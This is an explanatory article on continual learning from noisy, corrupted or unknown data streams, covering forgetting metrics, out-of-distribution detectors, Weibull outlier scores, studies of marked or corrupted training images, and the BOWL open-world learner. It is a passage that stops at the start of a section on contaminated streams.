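# Noisy and unknown data in continual learning, and whether to discard it

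## How a model learns from a stream, and what can be wrong with the data

Continual learning is the branch of machine learning in which a model keeps updating its parameters (the numbers, often millions of them, that determine its output) as new data arrives, instead of training once on a fixed collection of examples. The incoming data is called a stream. In *Streaming Continual Learning for Unified Adaptive Intelligence in Dynamic Environments*, Giannini, Ziffer and colleagues (2024) define a stream as a possibly endless, ordered sequence of items that the model receives one at a time.

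Most continual learning research assumes a clean stream, in which every item is relevant and correctly labelled. Real streams usually mix the data of interest with corrupted, mislabelled, irrelevant or unknown data. In *A Wholistic View of Continual Learning with Deep Neural Networks*, Mundt, Hong and colleagues (2020) complain that most continual learners fail as soon as they encounter unknown data or even minor corruptions. Discarding everything that looks bad would also remove some of the data the learner is meant to learn from.

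### Tasks in sequence, and forgetting

A model that identifies objects in pictures from a car's front camera might train on labelled pictures in three rounds, called tasks. The first task covers cars and trucks, the second pedestrians and cyclists, and the third traffic lights and stop signs. By the time the second task starts, most or all of the pictures from the first are no longer available.

This set-up is class-incremental learning. Each task brings new classes, and at test time the model has to choose among all the classes so far without being told which task a picture belongs to. In *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning*, Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018) give the example of a model that learns the ten handwritten digits two at a time. If the model is told the task at test time, it only has to choose between two digits rather than among all ten. Two other settings are common.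 In task-incremental learning, the model is told the task. In domain-incremental learning, the classes stay the same but their appearance changes, for example from summer roads to snowy ones.

Forgetting is the loss of accuracy on earlier tasks after training on later ones. It happens because each update to a neural network changes the parameters to reduce the error on the current examples. The second task has no examples of trucks, so nothing stops its updates from overwriting the parameters the network used to recognise them.

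Chaudhry and colleagues set out the two formulas that the field still uses. Write $a_{k,j}$ for the accuracy on task $j$ after the model has trained on tasks 1 to $k$. The average accuracy after task $k$ is

$$A_k = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} a_{k,j}$$

and the average forgetting is

$$F_k = \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j=1}^{k-1}\Big(\max_{l<k} a_{l,j} - a_{k,j}\Big).$$

Suppose the camera model scores as follows (the numbers are invented):

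| | Cars, trucks | Pedestrians, cyclists | Lights, signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| After task 1 | 0.90 | – | – |
| After task 2 | 0.70 | 0.85 | – |
| After task 3 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.90 |

Average accuracy at the end is (0.60 + 0.75 + 0.90) / 3 = 0.75. The model has lost 0.30 on the first task and 0.10 on the second, so average forgetting is 0.20. The formula compares final accuracy with the best past accuracy because accuracy on a task can rise before it falls. If accuracy on one task goes from 0.7 to 0.8, then to 0.6 and 0.5, the loss is 0.3. Comparing with the first value would give 0.2.

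Low forgetting alone doesn't show that a model is learning well. If the camera model is frozen after task 1, it forgets nothing, but it never learns to recognize pedestrians, and its average accuracy ends at 0.30. Chaudhry and colleagues call this failure intransigence, and measure it as the accuracy gap on the newest task between the continual learner and a model trained on all the data together. Intransigence matters when discarding data because a filter that rejects everything has the same effect as freezing the model.

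Accuracy also can't measure further forgetting once it reaches 0%. *The Gentle Collapse* (2026) reports 31 cases in which accuracy on a class had dropped to exactly 0%, yet the model's output probabilities still showed large differences in how thoroughly it had forgotten the class.

### Three defences, and learning without labels

Replay is the most popular defence against forgetting, according to *Re-Evaluating Continual Learning with Few-Shot Adaptation* (2026). The learner keeps a small store of past examples, the replay memory, and mixes them into later training. Chaudhry and colleagues stored at most 5% of the old data. *Survey on Online Streaming Continual Learning*, by Gunasekara, Pfahringer and colleagues, describes a common rule for filling the memory, reservoir sampling, which gives every item in the stream the same chance of being stored. If a tenth of the stream is faulty, about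 a tenth of the memory will be faulty too, and the model will train on those faults repeatedly.

A second approach puts a penalty on changing the weights (another word for the parameters). In elastic weight consolidation, the best-known version, training on a new task minimises

$$L_{\text{new}}(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_i^{\text{old}})^2$$

where $L_{\text{new}}$ is the error on the new task, $\theta_i^{\text{old}}$ is the value of parameter $i$ before the task began, $F_i$ estimates how much the model's output depends on that parameter, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. (This $F_i$ has nothing to do with the forgetting score above.) Parameters that matter a lot for old tasks become expensive to move. Nothing in the sum depends on whether the old value came from good data, so the penalty protects mistakes as firmly as knowledge.

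Distillation, the third defence, needs no old examples. The learner keeps a copy of the previous model, runs it on the new pictures, and trains the current model on both the copy's outputs and the new labels. Gunasekara and colleagues note that this can work poorly when the old and new tasks differ greatly. Contamination would plausibly hurt here too, because the old model produces some output even for a picture of pure static, and the new model is trained to match it.

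All three defences were developed for labelled data, but test-time adaptation (TTA) works without labels. In the usual procedure, as *WISE-ATTA* (2026) describes it, a trained model is deployed, receives unlabelled inputs in batches, and updates some of its parameters between one batch and the next. The camera model might adjust to fog while the car is driving through it. Corruptions, sensor changes and changes of style are the most widely studied case, according to *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026). Without labels, the learning signal has to come from the inputs and the model's own outputs. Many methods push the model towards more confident predictions. Others train on pseudo-labels, which are the model's predictions treated as true, so a wrong prediction can become its own training target. The natural baseline is the source model, meaning the model before any adaptation.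 If the adapted model performs worse than the source model, adaptation has done harm.

### What can go wrong on a driving camera

Automated-driving engineers have long lists of camera problems. *One Ontology to Rule Them All* (2022) includes dead pixels, broken lenses, dirt on the lens, overexposure and animals on the road. For a continual learner, most faults in the data fall into five kinds.

| Fault | On the camera | Error, or new knowledge? |
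|---|---|---|
| Corrupted input | Fog, motion blur, dirt on the lens | Either: the car will meet fog again, but a lens caked in mud shows nothing |
| Random noise | A broken sensor sends frames of random pixels | Error |
| Irrelevant image | Holiday photographs land in the training folder | Usually an error |
| Unknown class | A deer, when the model has no label for deer | Possibly new knowledge |
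| Wrong label | A truck with the label "car" | The label is an error; the picture may be fine |

Label noise can be closed-set or open-set. In closed-set noise, the true class is one of the current classes, as with the truck. In open-set noise it isn't, as when an annotator labels a deer "cyclist" because "deer" isn't an option. Correcting the label can make the truck picture usable immediately, but the deer picture needs a new class first.

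Most of the literature uses a coarser division between covariate shift, where inputs look different but the classes stay the same, and semantic shift, where new classes appear. Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025), in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, illustrate the first with a dog in a raincoat and the second with a fox shown to a model trained only on cats and dogs. Both count as out-of-distribution (OOD) data, meaning data from a different distribution than the training data. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats the two shifts as separate axes. They can occur together, for example when a model trained on daytime photos of cats and dogs is shown a deer at night.

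Which of these categories a picture falls into depends on what the model has already trained on and what it is used for. Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025), in *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*, point out that once a model has trained on fog, fog is no longer a special case for it. They also mention an earlier catalogue that lists traffic jams as anomalies, although some commercial driving systems operate only in traffic jams. Photographs of a deer and of a holiday are both real pictures of things the model has no label for. The deer is worth learning because the car might hit one, which can't be determined from the pixels alone.

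Gunasekara and colleagues distinguish a lasting change in the stream from a blip, in which a few foreign items appear briefly. The two can look the same at first. A foggy camera frame might be the first of a long winter, or the lens might have steamed up for a moment.

Researchers disagree about whether detectors should flag corrupted inputs. Some hold that a model should cope with every covariate shift, and that detectors should flag only new classes. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) argues that some covariate shifts leave the task without a sensible answer, and that the prediction should then be discarded. It describes a continuum from harmless corruption to damage that makes the task meaningless, with no agreed boundary. That seems right, and it means that any rule to always or never learn from corrupted inputs will be wrong for some of them.

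### Detectors and thresholds

Filtering means keeping some of the stream out of the update. It usually relies on a threshold $\tau$ and a detector, a function that gives each input $x$ a novelty score $s(x)$. The learner rejects $x$ if $s(x) \ge \tau$. A false rejection occurs when the learner rejects an example that the model should have learned from.

Say three ordinary road frames score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, and two unknown ones score 0.5 and 0.9. A threshold of 0.4 catches both unknowns and wrongly rejects one road frame. Raising it to 0.7 saves the road frame and lets an unknown through. To compare detectors without settling on a threshold, researchers use AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the detector's hits against its false alarms at every threshold. Ignoring ties, it equals

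$$\text{AUROC} = P\big(s(x_{\text{unknown}}) > s(x_{\text{known}})\big),$$

the chance that a random unknown scores above a random known. In the example, five of the six possible pairs are in the right order, so AUROC is 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

AUROC measures only how well the scores rank examples, so it can be high even when the scores look absurd. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, which labeled the noise as digits with an average confidence of 91%. Using low confidence as the novelty score still gave an AUROC of 0.90, because confidence was usually even higher for real digits.

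### The novelty dilemma

A filter can discard useful data even if its detector has a perfect AUROC. Suppose the detector scores every deer frame above every ordinary road frame. Its AUROC is perfect, but if the car should learn about deer, every deer frame the filter discards is a false rejection. A continual learner must learn from data unlike what it has seen, and harmful data also fits that description. A single novelty score measures how different the data is, but not whether it is worth learning.

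Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tested how well foreign images can be told apart from known ones and from each other. The known data was CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. They added five kinds of foreign image: photographs with tiny changes designed to fool the classifier, mirrored photographs, photographs with 20% of the pixels blacked out, butterflies, and handwritten digits. The best single score, based on distance from the known classes inside the network, separated known from foreign images with an AUROC of 0.84, but sorted the foreign images into their five kinds with an accuracy of only 0.49.

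The order of the scores is more worrying than the overlap. The deliberately deceptive photographs scored closer to normal data than the butterflies did, so a filter that discards the most novel items first would remove the butterflies, a valid new class, before the deceptive photographs.

Jaziri and colleagues also prove that a better score can't fully solve this. If different inputs can share the same score, as they can with practically any score on images, then two different foreign distributions exist whose scores are distributed identically to each other and to those of the known data. No test that uses only the score can tell them apart. The proof doesn't show that fog and deer are such a pair, so the measured overlap is stronger practical evidence.

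Their own method uses many measurements of each image instead of one, and sorts the CIFAR-10 kinds with 0.71 accuracy when it has labelled examples of each kind to train on. Combining the ordinary scores also reached 0.71 there, but on the larger ImageNet collection the new method scored 0.62 and the combined scores 0.34. More measurements therefore help, but a deployed learner won't have labelled examples of surprises that haven't happened yet. Knowing that something is a butterfly also doesn't settle whether anyone wants a butterfly class.

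Even the simpler task of detecting foreign data is less reliable than high AUROCs suggest. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. A distance-based detector reached an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance, because training had not required the network to learn the features that separate dogs from cats. Detectors that rely on uncertainty also make the opposite mistake. They treat ordinary photographs with several objects as foreign because such photographs make the classifier uncertain. On a driving camera, those would presumably be the frames of crowded junctions, which are worth keeping.

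Li and colleagues also found that training a model to be uncertain about a set of outlier images made it better at flagging most new classes, but reduced its accuracy on familiar classes under covariate shift by more than 10%. They conclude that designers have to choose deliberately between coping with changed data and detecting it.

Researchers have tried five broad responses to a suspicious item:

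- Reject it. The model never trains on it, and any knowledge it held is lost.
- Set it aside. The item waits in storage until more like it arrive or somebody looks at it, which takes memory and delays learning.
- Use it in a restricted way, for instance to preserve old outputs through distillation without teaching the model a new class.
- Make the update robust. Everything gets in, but the training rule limits how far a bad example can move the parameters. Good but unusual examples may then have less effect as well.
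- Ask for a label. A person can say "deer" or "broken sensor", which is information that no novelty score contains. People are slow and expensive, so a system such as *WISE-ATTA* has to work within a budget and decide when a question is worth asking.

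## Corrupted images in the training data

Mundt and colleagues argue that a continual learner should recognise unknown data and either reject it or set it aside for later. Their survey, which appeared in 2020 and then in *Neural Networks* in 2023, supports this with an experiment on corrupted training images. The evidence is weak, because corrupting a small random share of the images lowered accuracy by at most a few points. Later studies found that faults affecting most of a class or a whole task do much more damage, and an outlier filter is likely to miss them.

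### The closed-world argument

Researchers usually test a continual learner on held-out images from the same collections it trained on. Mundt and colleagues call this a closed world, because every test image belongs to a known class and looks much like the training images. A model can do well on such a test and still fail badly on other images. They show a network trained on pictures of clothing that classified an owl as a T-shirt with very high confidence.

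The owl is a single mistake for a model that has finished training, but a continual learner may also train on it, and the mistake can then affect later predictions. Mundt and colleagues give the example of a car that has to learn to drive in new surroundings while its sensors wear out or fail. The car has to keep what it has learned and also select which new data to learn from.

Mundt and colleagues argue that skipping images the model is uncertain about is unreliable, because a network's uncertainty means little for inputs far from its training data. For example, a network that learns to tell cars from aeroplanes by checking for blue sky may confidently classify a ship on a blue sea as an aeroplane. Training the network to reject examples of junk helps with that kind of junk, but nobody can collect examples of everything that might turn up.

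This warning is right, but it is too strong as a general rule. Uncertainty reveals some unknowns, but nobody knows in advance which ones.

Mundt and colleagues include their proposal in a new definition of continual learning, which requires the learner to be able to identify unknown examples at any time. If the learner has no control over the data stream, it can reject these examples. Otherwise it can set them aside, rank them by similarity to what it already knows, and learn from them later, perhaps after a person has grouped and labelled them. Several open-world learners, covered in the next section, do parts of this.

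Testing has become somewhat less closed since then. *Sequentially Acquiring Concept Knowledge to Guide Continual Learning* (2026) tests a class-incremental learner on images with altered contrast, frost and JPEG compression. But *Near-Zero Forgetting Is Not Enough* (2026) points out that the studies reporting almost no forgetting in pretrained robot-control models never tested the learned tasks under changed conditions. Both papers are about unusual data at test time. Fewer people have studied how corrupted data affects training.

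### How the outlier score works

The survey uses a score based on distance instead of uncertainty. *Unified Probabilistic Deep Continual Learning through Generative Replay and Open Set Recognition* (Mundt, Pliushch and colleagues, 2022) explains the score in detail.

The model is a variational autoencoder with a classifier attached. An encoder compresses each image into a latent vector $z$, a short list of numbers (60 in the survey's experiments). A decoder rebuilds the image from $z$, and a simple classifier predicts the class from it. Rebuilding the image takes more information than a plain classifier needs to separate its classes, and some of that extra information may show that an image is strange.

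Once the model has trained, the calculation has five steps:

1. For each class $c$, take the training images that the model classifies correctly and average their latent vectors. Call the average $\bar z_c$.
2. Measure the distance from each of those images to $\bar z_c$. The experiments use cosine distance, which is one minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors.
3. Fit a Weibull distribution to the distances. Statisticians use this curve for extreme values, such as the worst flood in a century. The fit concentrates on the largest distances (the 2022 experiments used a tail of 5% of the examples in each class) and gives a location $\tau_c$, a scale $\lambda_c$ and a shape $\kappa_c$.
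4. For a new image at distance $d_c$ from $\bar z_c$, with $d_c \ge \tau_c$, compute the outlier probability for each class:

$$\Omega_c = 1-\exp\left[-\left(\frac{d_c-\tau_c}{\lambda_c}\right)^{\kappa_c}\right]$$

5. Take the smallest $\Omega_c$ over all known classes as the image's score.

Without the last step, every truck would count as an outlier, because trucks are far from the average car. The "outlier probability" is the share of the fitted distribution that lies closer to the class average than the new image does. The name is a little misleading, because it isn't the probability that the image is useless.

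Say a model knows cars, with $\tau=0$, $\lambda=0.2$ and $\kappa=2$, and trucks, with $\tau=0$, $\lambda=0.3$ and $\kappa=2$ (all the numbers are invented):

| Image | Distance to cars | Distance to trucks | $\Omega$ for cars | $\Omega$ for trucks | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary truck | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.998 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Truck in heavy rain | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.998 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Frame of static | 0.7 | 0.6 | 1.000 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

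For the truck in the rain, the truck column is $1-e^{-(0.3/0.3)^2} = 1-e^{-1} = 0.63$.

When the learner chooses images for a person to label, Mundt and colleagues let it select only those that score between 0.5 and 0.95. This excludes the ordinary truck, which is too familiar, and the static, which is too strange, but allows the truck in the rain. The limits are a sensible way to keep a learner that looks for novelty from selecting useless images, but the method assumes that useful data is only moderately novel. A deer could easily be as far from both averages as the static is, and would then also score 0.98 and be excluded.

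The survey's experiment on task order has this problem. Mundt and colleagues used the same score to decide which classes of CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in a hundred classes, the model should learn next. Choosing the *most* outlying classes gave the best accuracy, and accuracy varied by as much as 10 points depending on the order. A high score therefore made a class a good choice, though it gets a single image discarded. The difference is that people had already approved every class in CIFAR-100, which the score doesn't take into account.

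The Weibull score can be much better than uncertainty at spotting data from a completely different source. In the 2022 work, Mundt and colleagues trained a model on pictures of clothing, set each detector's threshold so that it accepted 95% of ordinary clothing images, and then tested the detectors on other collections. Entropy, which is highest when the classifier spreads its probability evenly over the classes, flagged 44% of CIFAR-10 photographs and 38% of pictures of house numbers. The Weibull score flagged 96% and 97%. Averaging the predictions of 50 randomised passes through a retrained network, a standard way to improve uncertainty estimates, raised entropy's figures only to 64% and 59%. With a model trained on handwritten digits, though, entropy flagged at least 95% of every other collection they tried. The clothing model's unknowns were easy, since a house number looks nothing like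 a shirt, so its results are weak evidence about harder cases, such as a dog shown to a model that knows only cats.

### Corrupting 7.5% of CIFAR-10

For the survey's main robustness test, Mundt and colleagues corrupted 7.5% of the CIFAR-10 images. They used 15 types of corruption, including sensor noise, blur, snow, fog and changed contrast, at five severities each, and never corrupted the same image twice. They wanted too few corrupted images to matter to a model that trains on everything, but enough that a learner choosing a small selection could, in the worst case, pick only corrupted ones.

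The first test was active learning, in which the learner chooses which unlabelled images it wants labels for. It started with 100 random images, added 100 in each round, and continued training without resetting its weights. These are the accuracies after 28 rounds, with 2,900 images, averaged over five runs:

| Rule for choosing images | Clean data (%) | 7.5% corrupted (%) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
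| Random | 53.36 | 53.53 | +0.17 |
| Highest entropy | 53.72 | 50.06 | −3.66 |
| Lowest confidence | 54.51 | 51.91 | −2.60 |
| Worst reconstruction by the decoder | 55.22 | 50.85 | −4.37 |
| K-means clustering | 50.52 | 47.58 | −2.94 |
| Weibull score | 57.43 | 56.83 | −0.60 |

Choosing images by entropy, confidence or reconstruction was slightly better than choosing at random when the data was clean, but worse when some images were corrupted. These rules select images that are difficult for the model, which include corrupted ones. A random selection contains about 7.5% corrupted images on average, and in two fifths of those the corruption is at one of the two mildest levels, which people can barely notice.

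The entropy result is less certain than the averages suggest. Its five runs on clean data ranged from about 49% to 56%, and all five runs on corrupted data fell within that range. The drop for reconstruction is clearer because its best run on corrupted data was worse than its worst run on clean data.

The second test used core sets. A core set is a small sample that stands in for a whole collection, much as a replay memory does. Mundt and colleagues trained a model on the entire dataset, used it to choose a core set, and then retrained on the core set alone. Each cell gives the accuracy on clean data and then on corrupted data:

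| Rule for choosing the core set | 300 images (%) | 1,500 images (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 31.23 → 30.35 | 51.43 → 51.01 |
| K-means on latent vectors | 32.76 → 29.00 | 50.01 → 48.52 |
| K-means on pixels | 32.85 → 30.74 | 49.62 → 48.23 |
| Herding | 33.92 → 33.81 | 51.87 → 51.06 |
| Greedy k-centre | 22.82 → 22.19 | 42.41 → 42.37 |
| Weibull score | 34.16 → 34.18 | 53.35 → 53.28 |

K-means groups similar images and picks one near the centre of each group, so it does badly if corrupted images form groups of their own. Herding picks images that keep the sample's average close to the average of all the data, which tends to exclude outliers. Greedy k-centre always picks the image farthest from those it has already picked. It picks outliers even from clean data, so corruption hardly changes its accuracy. That accuracy is the lowest in the table with or without corruption, so the small drop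 doesn't show that the method is good.

The experiment seems to give the argument only limited support. Mundt and colleagues complain that most current systems "break immediately", but they are referring to predictions at deployment, while the experiment tests corrupted images in training. The largest loss they report there is 4.4 points. Elsewhere in the survey, changing only how the learner mixed stored and new images in each batch moved accuracy by more than 5 points.

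Random selection also withstood the corruption about as well as the Weibull score. Selecting by the Weibull score gave higher accuracy overall, but its lead over random selection in the active-learning test was larger on clean data (4.1 points) than on corrupted data (3.3 points). The score seems to pick better images in general, and avoiding corrupted ones explains little of its advantage.

Neither test trains a model on tasks in sequence, so neither measures forgetting. The active learner can choose from all ten classes in every round, and the core-set test starts with a model that has already trained on everything.

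The 2022 work does include a test of rejection on a sequence of tasks. Its learner uses generative replay, meaning it generates images of old classes to train on instead of storing real ones. Bad images make the next model worse, and that model then generates even worse ones. Mundt and colleagues used the Weibull score to discard bad images. Final accuracy on handwritten digits in five tasks was 87.31% with the filter, compared with 60.88% for a conventional version without it. On clothing, the figures were 66.14% and 62.72%.

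That is good evidence that rejection can help, but the learner was rejecting failed images it had generated itself, and it can always generate more. Rejecting a real image of a deer may lose information that the learner never sees again. The stream in this test also contained no unknown data, because Mundt and colleagues tested detection and sequential learning separately.

*Continual learning for rotating machinery fault diagnosis* (2025) did add noise during continual training, but to sensor data from machines instead of images. Average accuracy was 87.67% when 20% of the data had a 5% noise rate, and 86.35% when 40% of the data had a 30% noise rate. This 1.3-point drop under far heavier noise fits the CIFAR-10 result for random selection. Good examples seem to outweigh corrupted ones scattered at random among them.

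### A small mark on one class

Faults can be concentrated in one class of images. If a camera with one dead spot took most of the training pictures of pedestrians, those pictures would all have the same tiny mark. Guo, Chen and Yu (2023), in *Out-of-distribution forgetting*, studied how such a mark affects a continual learner. They argue that the survey's core-set test could not have revealed this damage, because the model in that test had access to the whole dataset from the start.

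Their main experiment had ten tasks, one for each handwritten digit. For the digit 3, they set a square of four pixels in the bottom right corner to a fixed dark grey on 90% of the training images. The labels were correct, and the test images were unmarked. The learner used OWM (orthogonal weights modification), which limits forgetting by restricting weight updates to directions that barely affect the network's responses to earlier inputs.

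| Training images of the digit 3 | Accuracy on 3 right after learning it (%) | Accuracy on 3 after all ten digits (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No marks | 99.54 | 89.33 |
| 90% marked | 92.85 | 51.90 |

At first the mark lowered accuracy on the affected digit by about 7 points, to 93%, which might not have worried an engineer. By the end the drop had grown to 37 points, while the other digits were almost unaffected. Guo and colleagues call this out-of-distribution forgetting.

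They found it with most of the other methods they tried. Three replay methods ended with 60% to 72% accuracy on the marked digit, compared with 83% to 90% without the mark. On CIFAR-10 they marked the second of ten classes. For the replay methods the mark was a single white pixel on half of the images, and for the others it was a white square of four pixels on 90% of them. The final accuracies on that class were:

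| Method | Defence against forgetting | No marks (%) | Marked (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OWM | Restricted updates | 52.60 | 33.75 |
| AOP | Restricted updates | 60.10 | 27.70 |
| iCaRL | Replay | 68.88 | 55.12 |
| ER | Replay | 54.84 | 46.84 |
| GDumb | Replay | 74.38 | 65.95 |
| DER++ | Replay | 85.20 | 80.82 |
| CN-DPM | Separate parameters | 44.76 | 45.92 |

The table can't show which method is the most robust because the marks differed. The drops for ER and GDumb are also not much larger than the variation between runs. But iCaRL's 14-point drop is large for a mark of one white pixel.

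Guo and colleagues suggest that the network learns to recognise the class by the mark. The defence against forgetting then protects the mark's connection to the label, but not some features of the digit's shape, which later digits with similar shapes overwrite. In a variant of the experiment with a different disturbance, accuracy on 3 fell most when the network learned 5 and 8, the digits whose features in the network overlapped most with those of unmarked 3s. The explanation also fits CN-DPM's result, since later tasks can't overwrite parameters that are separate from their own. The drawback is that the model keeps growing as tasks arrive.

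When Guo and colleagues trained a network on all ten digits together, the same marks had a negligible effect, so the damage depends on learning in sequence. It also depends on how many images are marked, because accuracy stayed roughly level until the marked share became high. The marked class's position in the sequence matters too. When iCaRL learned 100 classes in sequence, marking the second class reduced final accuracy on it from 47.4% to 28.0%, while marking the 50th or the 90th lowered accuracy by only about 3 points, which is within the variation between runs.

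A later study of marked images, *Diagnosing Shortcut-Induced Rigidity in Continual Learning* (Gu and Shi, 2025), found no such collapse. Gu and Shi put a magenta square on every training image of some classes in the second of two tasks. With the replay method DER++, accuracy on those classes was 60.1% with the square present and 67.6% with it blacked out, so the network did not depend on the square. But the study could not have found such a collapse, because training ended after the second task, and Guo and colleagues saw most of the damage only after further tasks.

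An outlier filter would probably miss this fault. The Weibull score measures how far an image is from its class average, and if 90% of the images have the mark, the average includes it, so the marked images would look typical. If the filter rejected any images, they might be the unmarked 10%, which the learner needs most. Because the class is new, there is no older, clean average to compare with. Guo and colleagues didn't run such a filter, so this prediction rests only on how the score works. Checking the camera seems more likely to find the fault than checking each image.

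Guo and colleagues' own remedy is to add noise. Before the first digit, they trained the network on random noise images, about four times as many as there are digit images, with "noise" as an eleventh class. Final accuracy on the marked digit rose from 51.90% to 85.17%. Without any marks, it fell slightly, from 89.33% to 86.31%. This is one method on an easy dataset, and they call it preliminary. Still, training on noise helped here because the network had a correct label for it.

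### A whole task from a faulty sensor

In *Addressing The Devastating Effects Of Single-Task Data Poisoning In Exemplar-Free Continual Learning*, Pawlak, Twardowski and colleagues (2025) studied a more extreme case, applying one ordinary corruption, such as blur, to every training image in a single task, as if a sensor had been faulty only during that task. The other tasks and the test images were clean, and the learners had no replay memory.

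One experiment split CIFAR-100 into six tasks and corrupted the fourth. The learner used distillation to limit forgetting. Average final accuracy over the six tasks fell from 48.8% to 39.1%. Accuracy on the corrupted task fell from 61.7% to 45.5%, while the two later tasks lost only about 1 point. The three earlier tasks must therefore have lost about 13 points each on average, although their data was clean.

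Distillation plausibly makes this worse. If every new image is blurred, matching the old model's outputs preserves how the network handles blurred images but does less to protect how it handles sharp ones. The effect varied a lot, though. Overall accuracy fell by only 2.7 points with distillation on CIFAR-10, and by 1.0 point on CIFAR-100 with elastic weight consolidation, which penalizes changes to important weights.

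In joint training on CIFAR-10, corruption lowered overall accuracy by 18.2 points, compared with 2.7 in sequential training. Accuracy on the corrupted classes fell from 93.6% to 0.1% in joint training, presumably because the network learned to identify those classes by their corruption and so almost never assigned clean images to them. Corruption left the other tasks unharmed in joint training, so Pawlak and colleagues' conclusion that it does more harm in sequential training is true of those tasks but not of overall accuracy.

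A few clean images seem to help a great deal. When only half of the task's classes had corrupted images, corrupting 80% of the images in those classes did much less damage than corrupting all of them. The mildest corruption had a negligible effect on other tasks. Replay also reduced the damage, because the stored images from earlier tasks were clean.

Ordinary filters are poorly suited to this situation because they are designed for data in which only a small part is faulty, and here most or all of the images are. Checking accuracy on held-out data doesn't help much either, because the held-out images normally come from the same task and have the same fault. The learner was reasonably accurate on corrupted held-out images but did much worse on clean ones.

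Pawlak and colleagues therefore propose rejecting whole tasks. The learner saves its weights before each task, trains, and then measures how much the network's activations changed from layer to layer. If the change grows faster than it did on an early task the designers trust, the learner restores the saved weights and skips the task. In a test where 8% of the tasks were corrupted throughout, the method caught 80% of the corrupted tasks and classified 92.3% of all tasks correctly.

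That second number is less impressive than it looks, because a learner that never rejected anything would be right on about 92% of tasks. Out of 100 tasks, the method would reject about 6 of the 8 corrupted ones and about 6 of the 92 clean ones. Nearly half of the rejected tasks would therefore be clean, and each false rejection would keep the learner from learning ten new classes. A stricter threshold would reject fewer clean tasks but let more corrupted ones through. Whether that would be better depends on how much damage a corrupted task does. For the sequential learners, the damage ranged from almost nothing to a loss of 14.5 points of overall accuracy, which came from corrupting only one of the two classes in a CIFAR-10 task.

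## Sorting unknown inputs into data to reject and data to learn

A learner that rejects a whole task also loses every new class in it. In open-world learning, the learner instead detects unknown data, discards the useless part and learns from the rest. *A Review of Open-World Learning and Steps Toward Open-World Learning Without Labels* (Jafarzadeh, Dhamija and colleagues, 2020) assigns this sorting to a component called the novelty manager. When the detector flags an input, the manager sends it to an ignore set or a buffer. Another component groups similar items in the buffer. The manager checks the quality of each group, then makes it a new class, returns it to the buffer or ignores it. In the paper's tests on ImageNet, learners with this kind of management did significantly better than simple combinations of standard parts.

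*Unifying Continual Learning, OOD Detection & Open World Learning* (Liu, 2023) gives an example of why detection alone isn't enough. During a road test, a self-driving car stopped at an empty T-junction and would not move because a sensor had detected a pebble. If the car had asked the people inside about the unknown object, they would have told it to go ahead, and it could have learned about pebbles for next time.

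### How BOWL sorts a stream

*BOWLL* (Kamath, Mitchell, Mundt and colleagues, 2024; published as *BOWL*, 2026) describes a learner that sorts unknown inputs using numbers that many image networks already store in their batch-normalisation layers. These layers rescale the values passing through the network to a standard mean and spread. Each layer keeps a running mean and standard deviation of the values it received during training, which together roughly describe normal data.

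To reject unusual inputs, BOWL compares their values inside the network with these statistics. For one layer with $d$ values $x_i$, stored means $\mu_i$ and stored standard deviations $\sigma_i$, the score is

$$\eta_1 = \eta_0 - d\ln\eta_0, \qquad \eta_0=\sum_{i=1}^{d}\frac{(x_i-\mu_i)^2}{\sigma_i^2}.$$

For normal data each term of the sum averages 1, so $\eta_0$ is close to $d$, which is also where $\eta_1$ is lowest. Take a layer with 100 values (the inputs are invented):

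| Input | $\eta_0$ | $\eta_1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100 | −361 |
| Unusually weak response | 25 | −297 |
| Unusually strong response | 400 | −199 |

A threshold of −320 rejects both unusual inputs. With $\eta_0$ alone, the weak response would look more normal than the ordinary one, and Kamath and colleagues found that some data they wanted to discard did produce very small values.

BOWL scores small batches instead of single images and accepts or rejects each batch whole. It sets the threshold by scoring samples drawn from its replay memory, so the memory determines what counts as normal.

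BOWL then chooses which of the accepted images to have labelled. Like the Weibull rule, its score is meant to avoid images that are too familiar or too strange. It multiplies a measure of novelty by a measure of similarity:

$$\gamma=\tfrac12\big(1+\ln(2\pi\sigma^2)\big)\times s$$

Here $\sigma$ is the spread of the image's values inside the network after normalisation, and $s$ is its average cosine similarity, pixel by pixel, to the other accepted images. With invented numbers:

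| Image | $\sigma$ | Novelty | Similarity $s$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar truck | 1 | 1.42 | 0.8 | 1.14 |
| Deer | 2 | 2.11 | 0.7 | 1.48 |
| Frame of static | 3 | 2.52 | 0.3 | 0.76 |

The deer correctly scores highest. But the similarity term relies on most of the accepted images being relevant. If most were holiday photographs, holiday photographs would count as typical.

BOWL uses the same score to choose which images stay in its replay memory of 5,000. It also generates an equal number of artificial images of old classes, by starting from random noise and adjusting the pixels until the network assigns them to the chosen class and their statistics match the stored statistics. It trains only on the memory and the generated images, then picks more images to label and repeats until none are left.

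BOWL learned three digit datasets in sequence and reached 88.5% accuracy using about 5% of the training images. Ordinary sequential training on all the images reached 89.7%, so discarding most of this clean, repetitive stream lowered accuracy only slightly. Both results were well below the 97.7% reached by training on all three datasets together.

### A stream that was mostly contaminated

Kamath and colleagues also ran BOWL and ordinary continual learners on a contaminated stream. This is the most direct comparison so far between a learner that sorts its data and learners that don't.

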